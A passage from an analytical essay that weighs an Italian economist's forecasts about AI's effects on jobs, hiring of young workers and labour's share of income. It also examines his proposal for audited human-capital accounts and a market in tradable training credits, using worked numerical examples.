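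Employers have good reasons to hire fewer people rather than dismiss staff. Dismissals are expensive, experienced staff know the firm, and an ageing workforce will shrink as people retire. Sacchi and colleagues note that earlier automation also reduced employment more through lower hiring than through dismissals.

The American data fit his heading well. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 19% relative to less exposed ones between November 2022 and June 2026. The gap has widened from 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable loss, and the decline occurred only in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work. There were 7.5% fewer advertisements for entry-level jobs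 in May 2026 than a year earlier, and 14.7% more for senior jobs. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a similar pattern inside firms that adopt AI, and traced most of the fall in junior employment to slower hiring.

In the United Kingdom, Klein Teeselink estimated that firms exposed to AI cut junior positions by 5.8% and senior ones by 2.5%. Job advertisements fell most for technical and creative workers such as software engineers and designers. This fits poorly with the three-way forecast, because Goldman's economists rated computing only slightly above average for exposure, and Carnevale Maffè's heading places it in the large group where AI raises productivity. Productivity may well have risen in computing, but the field also has some of the clearest losses for beginners.

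Economists still disagree about how much of this fall AI has caused. When employers cut hiring for any reason, beginners suffer most, because they are looking for their first job. Some economists therefore argue that a general slowdown explains part of the fall. The comparison with less exposed occupations only partly answers this objection, because technology firms had hired unusually fast before 2022.

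Italy does not yet show the same pattern. Bank of Italy researchers found no systematic effect on employment in firms that adopted AI. Sacchi and colleagues interviewed managers at eight large Italian companies that adopted AI early, and found reorganised roles but no net replacement of staff, although managers may be reluctant to admit to cuts. Passerini and Seghezzi report that the share of Italian job advertisements asking for AI skills nearly doubled, from 0.71% in 2024 to 1.37% in 2025, and that demand for entry-level roles seems to be rising. But employers could be advertising for juniors who know AI while offering fewer junior jobs overall. The warning about "low hiring" is therefore plausible for Italy, but the available data neither confirm it nor rule it out.

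Demography could soften the effect, because a smaller generation needs fewer first jobs. In *Intelligenza artificiale, produttività e il futuro del lavoro*, Arcano, Capacci and colleagues (2024) argue that low birth rates will leave advanced countries short of workers rather than jobs. But a shortage of nurses does little to help a law graduate whom no firm will train, and firms that stop hiring juniors will eventually lack experienced staff.

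### The people who use AI and the people who don't

Another slide quotes Artur Niemczewski, an insurance executive, as saying that AI will not replace professionals, but "those who use it will replace those who don't". This is sensible career advice, but as a forecast it is consistent with almost any number of jobs.

An accounting firm with 500 clients needs ten accountants if each can serve 50. If AI lets each serve 80, the firm needs only seven. All seven use AI, as Niemczewski predicts, but three jobs are gone. The firm would keep all ten accountants if it grew to 800 clients, and would need thirteen if it grew to 1,000. Learning to use AI doesn't protect anyone once all ten have learned it. The slogan also conflicts with the first part of his forecast, in which AI replaces people in legal and administrative work whether or not they use it.

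### Manual work and the new robots

The forecast for manual work depends on what robots can do. Hatzius and colleagues estimated that 25% of American work was exposed. That share rose to only 27% when they assumed instead that AI could handle much harder tasks, but to 35% when they assumed that AI and robots together could automate physical tasks.

How soon that matters depends on how reliable such robots become. A robot that packs car parts on a production line and handles 96% of them correctly would fail on 20 parts in a shift of 500, and someone would have to fix those mistakes. Less structured work is even harder, because each job would present a new situation.

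Few Italian firms are near this stage. Sacchi and colleagues report that 16.4% of firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2025, and that about 6% of those used it to move machines, or roughly one firm in a hundred. His forecast therefore holds for now, but it is least secure for repetitive work in factories and warehouses. A robot that can pack car parts is much less of a threat to a plumber in an old Milanese apartment building. The heading concerns generative AI, however, and elsewhere in the 2024 deck he expected computer vision to have a much greater impact in industry and logistics.

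### Cipolletta's case for lower productivity

His forecast leaves out what happens to people who lose office jobs. Innocenzo Cipolletta, an economist who chairs Italy's private equity and venture capital association, thinks many will end up in less productive work. *Senza crescita l'algoritmo taglia i lavori* (Cipolletta, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary delivery company that uses AI to halve its office staff and manage more riders.

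| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Office staff, paid 30 each | 100 | 50 |
| Riders, paid 10 each | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Wage bill | 13,000 | 16,500 |
| Value of output | 22,000 | 30,460 |
| Profit and other costs | 9,000 | 13,960 |
| Output per worker | 20.0 | 19.7 |

Before AI, output is worth about 1.69 times the wage bill. Cipolletta applies that ratio to the 500 new riders, who are paid 5,000 in total and so add 8,460 to output. Employment and profit rise, but output per worker falls slightly.

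Average output per worker falls because riders now make up more of the workforce, although no rider has become less productive. If the company had kept 1,000 riders and sold the same amount, output per worker would have risen to almost 21, and 50 jobs would have disappeared. The fall also depends on customers wanting 38% more output, which is an odd assumption in an argument about weak demand. Cipolletta argues more broadly that in a slow-growing country, displaced office workers must emigrate or accept badly paid jobs, so the economy has to grow before productivity can rise.

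Hatzius and colleagues assumed the opposite, that most displaced workers would find jobs only slightly less productive than their old ones. Italian records from 2013 to 2023, mostly from before ChatGPT, offer some support for Cipolletta's view. In the Bank of Italy study that Sacchi and colleagues describe, 13% of workers in the jobs AI could most easily replace moved to occupations with little exposure to AI, compared with 9% of those whose work AI complements. People who moved the other way, into exposed occupations, got larger pay rises.

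## His proposal to treat skills as capital and trade training credits

Carnevale Maffè's most unusual proposal is about who should pay when workers' skills go out of date. In his January 2026 deck, he proposed a market in which firms that run down skills must buy credits from organisations that build them. He had described the same market in almost the same words in *Da lavoro a potenza* (2021), 13 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody appears to have published a response to the proposal.

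### Labour's falling share of income

Labour's share of income is the part of an economy's output that workers receive in pay and benefits. It equals hourly pay divided by output per hour, so it falls when productivity grows faster than pay. In the 2026 deck, he showed that the share of income going to profits in the United States had risen, while the share going to wages had fallen to a record low.

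The share has fallen further since then. In the US business sector, excluding farms, it fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). It was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Hourly pay is therefore about 17% lower relative to output per hour than in 2000. Corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter.

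A separate measure covers the whole economy but leaves out self-employed earnings. On that measure, employees received 49.6% of income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which they get less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

AI can explain little of this fall. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the business-sector share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the decline came before generative AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. But he warned that the share could keep falling if a few AI companies take most of the gains (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

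The charts Carnevale Maffè takes from *Radical Markets*, a book by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, suggest another cause, which he acknowledges in a heading about "superstar firms". One chart uses research by the economist Simcha Barkai, who found that the shares of both labour and capital had fallen, while pure profit, what remains after a firm has paid for both, had risen. If market power is the cause, owners of ordinary capital have lost out along with workers, and turning labour into capital would not restore workers' share. Stronger competition policy would be a more direct remedy. The charts use American data, and he gives no equivalent figure for Italy.

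### From labour to capital

He argues that people have debated how to replace labour with capital, and should now discuss how to turn labour into capital. He illustrates the change with the joule, which measures work done, and the watt, which measures power, the rate of doing work. He probably means that an employer who pays for hours is buying work, whereas a skill is a lasting capacity, like the power rating of an engine.

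He starts from the premise that skills are an asset rather than a cost. Accountants spread the cost of a €5,000 machine over its life, but they normally charge a €5,000 course to the year in which the firm pays for it, even if it makes a technician more productive for five years. A manager who wants to protect this year's profit therefore has a reason to cut the course first. Economists have treated skills as capital since the 1960s, so the premise is not controversial, but unlike the machine, the skill belongs to the technician rather than the firm.

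He then argues that firms harm everyone else when they "exploit" workers without training them for new conditions. He calls this harm "organisational CO2". The worker becomes less employable, and a later employer or the state has to pay for retraining.

The comparison with pollution is only partly right, because a factory causes its emissions, while a firm that employs a translator for ten years does not cause the translator's loss when translation software improves. Workers can also ask for higher pay in a job that teaches them nothing, and the firm then already bears some of the cost. His premise is strongest when workers could not have foreseen the change or when taxpayers fund the retraining, and rapid progress in AI makes both more likely.

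He concludes that if the harm is real, someone should measure it and make the firm pay. This is the usual economic argument for taxing pollution, and it depends on being able to measure the damage.

He calls the new stage of the economy "orgware". He associates hardware with the assembly line and software with turning technical information into formal rules. In the orgware stage, value comes from human and "hybrid" capital, which seems to mean people working with AI. The Soviet systems scientist Gennady Dobrov had already used the word "orgware" in the 1970s.

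The idea fits the evidence that firms gain from technology when they reorganise around it. But he treats business processes and employees' skills as the same kind of capital, though firms can own processes much more easily than skills. When a buyer resigns, for example, the firm keeps a good purchasing process but loses the buyer's skill.

### The human-capital account

To measure skills, he would have firms publish a human-capital account in the notes to their financial statements. Independent auditors would certify it periodically, and a new international accounting standard would set the rules for an impairment test. For an ordinary asset, this test compares its value in the firm's books with what it can still earn or sell for, and the firm writes off any shortfall.

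The account would also include a "stress test" of the firm's stock of skills. The term comes from banking, where regulators estimate how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession. At an engineering firm with 20 draughtsmen, auditors might ask how much the draughtsmen's skills would still be worth if AI produced half of the drawings. He doesn't specify any scenarios or a unit of measurement.

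He expects investors to care about the results, because environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria cover training and the quality of work and can affect a firm's access to capital. This pressure would reach few Italian firms directly. In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit mandatory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Italy's smallest companies don't have to publish the notes in which the account would appear.

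### How the credits would work

A firm with a negative balance after an audit would have to buy training credits from organisations with a positive one. Buyers and sellers would set the price, and their trading would produce and update a standard list of skills. A public authority would oversee the market.

He also proposes a secondary market in "training derivatives", contracts whose value depends on the price of particular skills. For example, a manufacturer that expects to need credits for robot maintenance in 2029 could buy a call option, the right to buy them later at a price fixed now. If many firms did so, the option would rise in price, and technical schools would have a reason to open more courses. A training company could buy a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price, to protect itself against a fall in demand.

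He wants these prices to guide what schools and universities teach. But a reliable price needs many buyers and sellers for each skill, and most skills are too specialised for that. Schools can already learn a good deal from wages and job advertisements.

He gives no formula for the balance, so this example with two firms is only illustrative. Auditors count the skill points each firm's workers gain through certified training and subtract the points they lose as their skills go out of date.

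| | Rossi, logistics | Bianchi, automation |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 300 | 60 |
| Points gained through training | 100 | 310 |
| Balance | −200 | +250 |
| Cost of training per point | €400 | €250 |

Rossi could close its deficit by training its own staff for €80,000. If it instead buys 200 credits from Bianchi at €300 each, it pays €60,000 and saves €20,000. Bianchi spent €50,000 producing those credits, so it gains €10,000. Together the two firms are €30,000 better off, because the training took place at Bianchi, where it cost less.

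However, Rossi's workers are still 200 points behind. Carbon offsets can work because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so a cut in one place makes up for emissions in another. A course for Bianchi's technicians doesn't train a warehouse clerk at Rossi. The authority could require Rossi to spend the money on its own staff, but then it would be imposing a training obligation rather than running an offset market.

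The market could also pay for training that would have happened anyway. If Bianchi had already planned its courses, Rossi's €60,000 would add no skills. Bianchi also has 50 credits left over. If most firms had a surplus, the price would fall towards zero and Rossi could neglect its staff almost for free. Governments avoid this in carbon trading by capping total emissions, but Carnevale Maffè proposes no equivalent limit.

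### Triple Zero

The credits are meant to create demand for training. For the supply side, he proposes "Triple Zero" human capital, with no mismatch between workers and jobs, no unemployment and no inactivity.

To end mismatch, he wants standard descriptions of jobs and workers' profiles, so that employers and workers know what the other offers. In the 2021 deck he sketched a shared database of certified work and education records. Workers would authorise access to their personal data, approved algorithms would search it, and unions and employers would use summaries in national wage bargaining.

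Mismatch is a problem in Italy. At the end of 2023 there were 1.8 million unemployed people, yet employers had trouble filling 45% of the 5.5 million openings that year, according to Lisciandro's *Le persone non trovano lavoro, le aziende non trovano lavoratori* (2024). *Dalla disoccupazione al mismatch*, a paper in Bocconi's repository, argues that matching has replaced unemployment as the central issue. Better records would help employers find suitable people, but they would not increase the number of people with scarce skills or get workers to relocate, for example a nurse in Naples to a job in Bergamo.

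He proposes to end unemployment by making every employment contract open-ended, with no set number of hours. Each contract would define a task, measures of success and the cost to either the employer or the worker of ending it. He doesn't explain what happens when the task is finished. If the employer can stop offering hours, the worker could have a contract but no income, and there would be "zero unemployment" only by definition.

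Italy has already tried a version of exit costs fixed in advance. The Jobs Act, a set of labour reforms begun in 2014, introduced an open-ended contract whose protection grows with length of service. According to *Precarietà e bassi salari*, a critical report on the reform, the Act was meant to make dismissals cheaper. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a formula that based compensation for unfair dismissal on length of service alone, because judges must be able to consider each case. His contracts would probably face a similar challenge.

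Some evidence does support his approach. Massimiliano Bratti, Maurizio Conti and Giovanni Sulis (2021) studied a 2012 reform that made dismissals less costly in Italian firms with more than 15 employees. These firms then trained more workers, apparently because they relied less on temporary contracts.

He would make distance-learning courses compulsory, with tests and certificates, to end inactivity. People without a contract would receive a negative income tax, a state payment to those who earn too little, until their first job offer. The payment could also top up low earnings to a minimum annual income.

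He gives no amounts, and much depends on the design. Suppose the minimum is €8,000 and someone earns €4,000. If the state makes up the difference, the person has €8,000, the same as someone who earned nothing. If the state instead reduces the payment by 50 cents for every euro earned, the person receives €6,000 and has €10,000 in total. The second version rewards work but costs more. Paying an average of €6,000 to two million people would cost €12 billion a year, compared with roughly €8 billion in 2022 for Italy's citizenship income, a benefit since abolished.

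Compulsory courses would also fail to address many of the reasons people are out of the workforce. According to Business24, Italy's public research institute INAPP put the inactivity rate at 33.6% among working-age people and 58.2% among women in the south. An online course does little for a woman who cannot find childcare or a job near her home. The tests would have the same weakness as his own students' exams, because people taking them at home could use ChatGPT.

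He titled his slide on credits "Not from the benevolence of the baker", after Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of those who sell it. But his market would need auditors, an accounting standard, a public authority, compulsory purchases and courses, and public money. He criticises the AI Act's paperwork, yet his own proposal would require a lot of regulation, much of it falling on firms that merely employ people.

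### Who owns a skill?

Accountants have a good reason for keeping most skills off the balance sheet. Under IAS 38, the international standard for intangible assets, a firm can count something as an asset only if it controls the future benefits. A firm usually lacks this control over skilled staff and the benefits of training them, because people can leave. The standard allows firms to describe skills in the notes, so his account is feasible, but it rules out the larger change he wants, which is to move skills from costs to assets.

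Football clubs are a well-known exception. They can record the fee paid for a player as an asset because his registration stops him from simply joining a rival. But such values can be unreliable. In 2023 an Italian sports court took ten points from Juventus over transfers whose inflated values had improved the club's accounts. Auditors would find it harder to value office workers, who have no transfer fees.

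His proposed charge for quitting would give employers some of the control that football clubs have over their players. It would also protect firms that train workers from rivals that hire them away. But treating skills as capital helps workers only if they own that capital, and a worker who has to pay to leave has less power to ask for a raise. The charge could therefore reduce labour's share of income, which is the problem he started with.

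Poaching does seem to discourage training. Giorgio Brunello and Maria De Paola (2008) found that Italian firms train less in provinces with denser economic activity, where workers have more employers to choose from. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in the 1990s why firms still pay for some general training. When changing jobs is difficult, training raises wages by less than it raises productivity, so the employer keeps part of the gain.

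Credits could help solve the problem of poaching if auditors count only the training a firm provides, because Bianchi would then keep its credits even if its technicians left for Rossi. If auditors count all the skills in a firm, Rossi could eliminate its deficit by hiring those technicians, and the scheme would reward poaching. He refers to the "stock" of skills, which suggests the second method.

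### Italy's existing training levy

Italy already has a simpler way to share the cost of training. Firms pay 0.30% of their payroll to the social security agency and can direct the money to a training fund run jointly by employers' associations and unions. They can then apply for grants to train their staff. If Rossi has 100 employees who earn €30,000 each, it contributes €9,000 a year, far less than the €60,000 it spent on credits in the example. The levy is the same whether or not a firm trains its workers, a weakness his credits are meant to correct.

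The funds' results have been modest. The OECD (2019) found in *Adult Learning in Italy* that much of the training they financed was in compulsory subjects such as workplace safety, and that small firms were less likely to benefit. Only about a fifth of Italian adults took part in job-related training, half the OECD average. This doesn't prove that the funds failed, because participation might have been lower without them, and 0.30% of payroll doesn't buy much training.

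Bigger incentives do not always produce more training either. When the Dutch government gave employers an extra tax deduction for training workers over 40, Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek (2004) found that workers just over 40 received 15–20% more training than those just under 40. Most of the difference came from employers postponing courses until workers turned 40.
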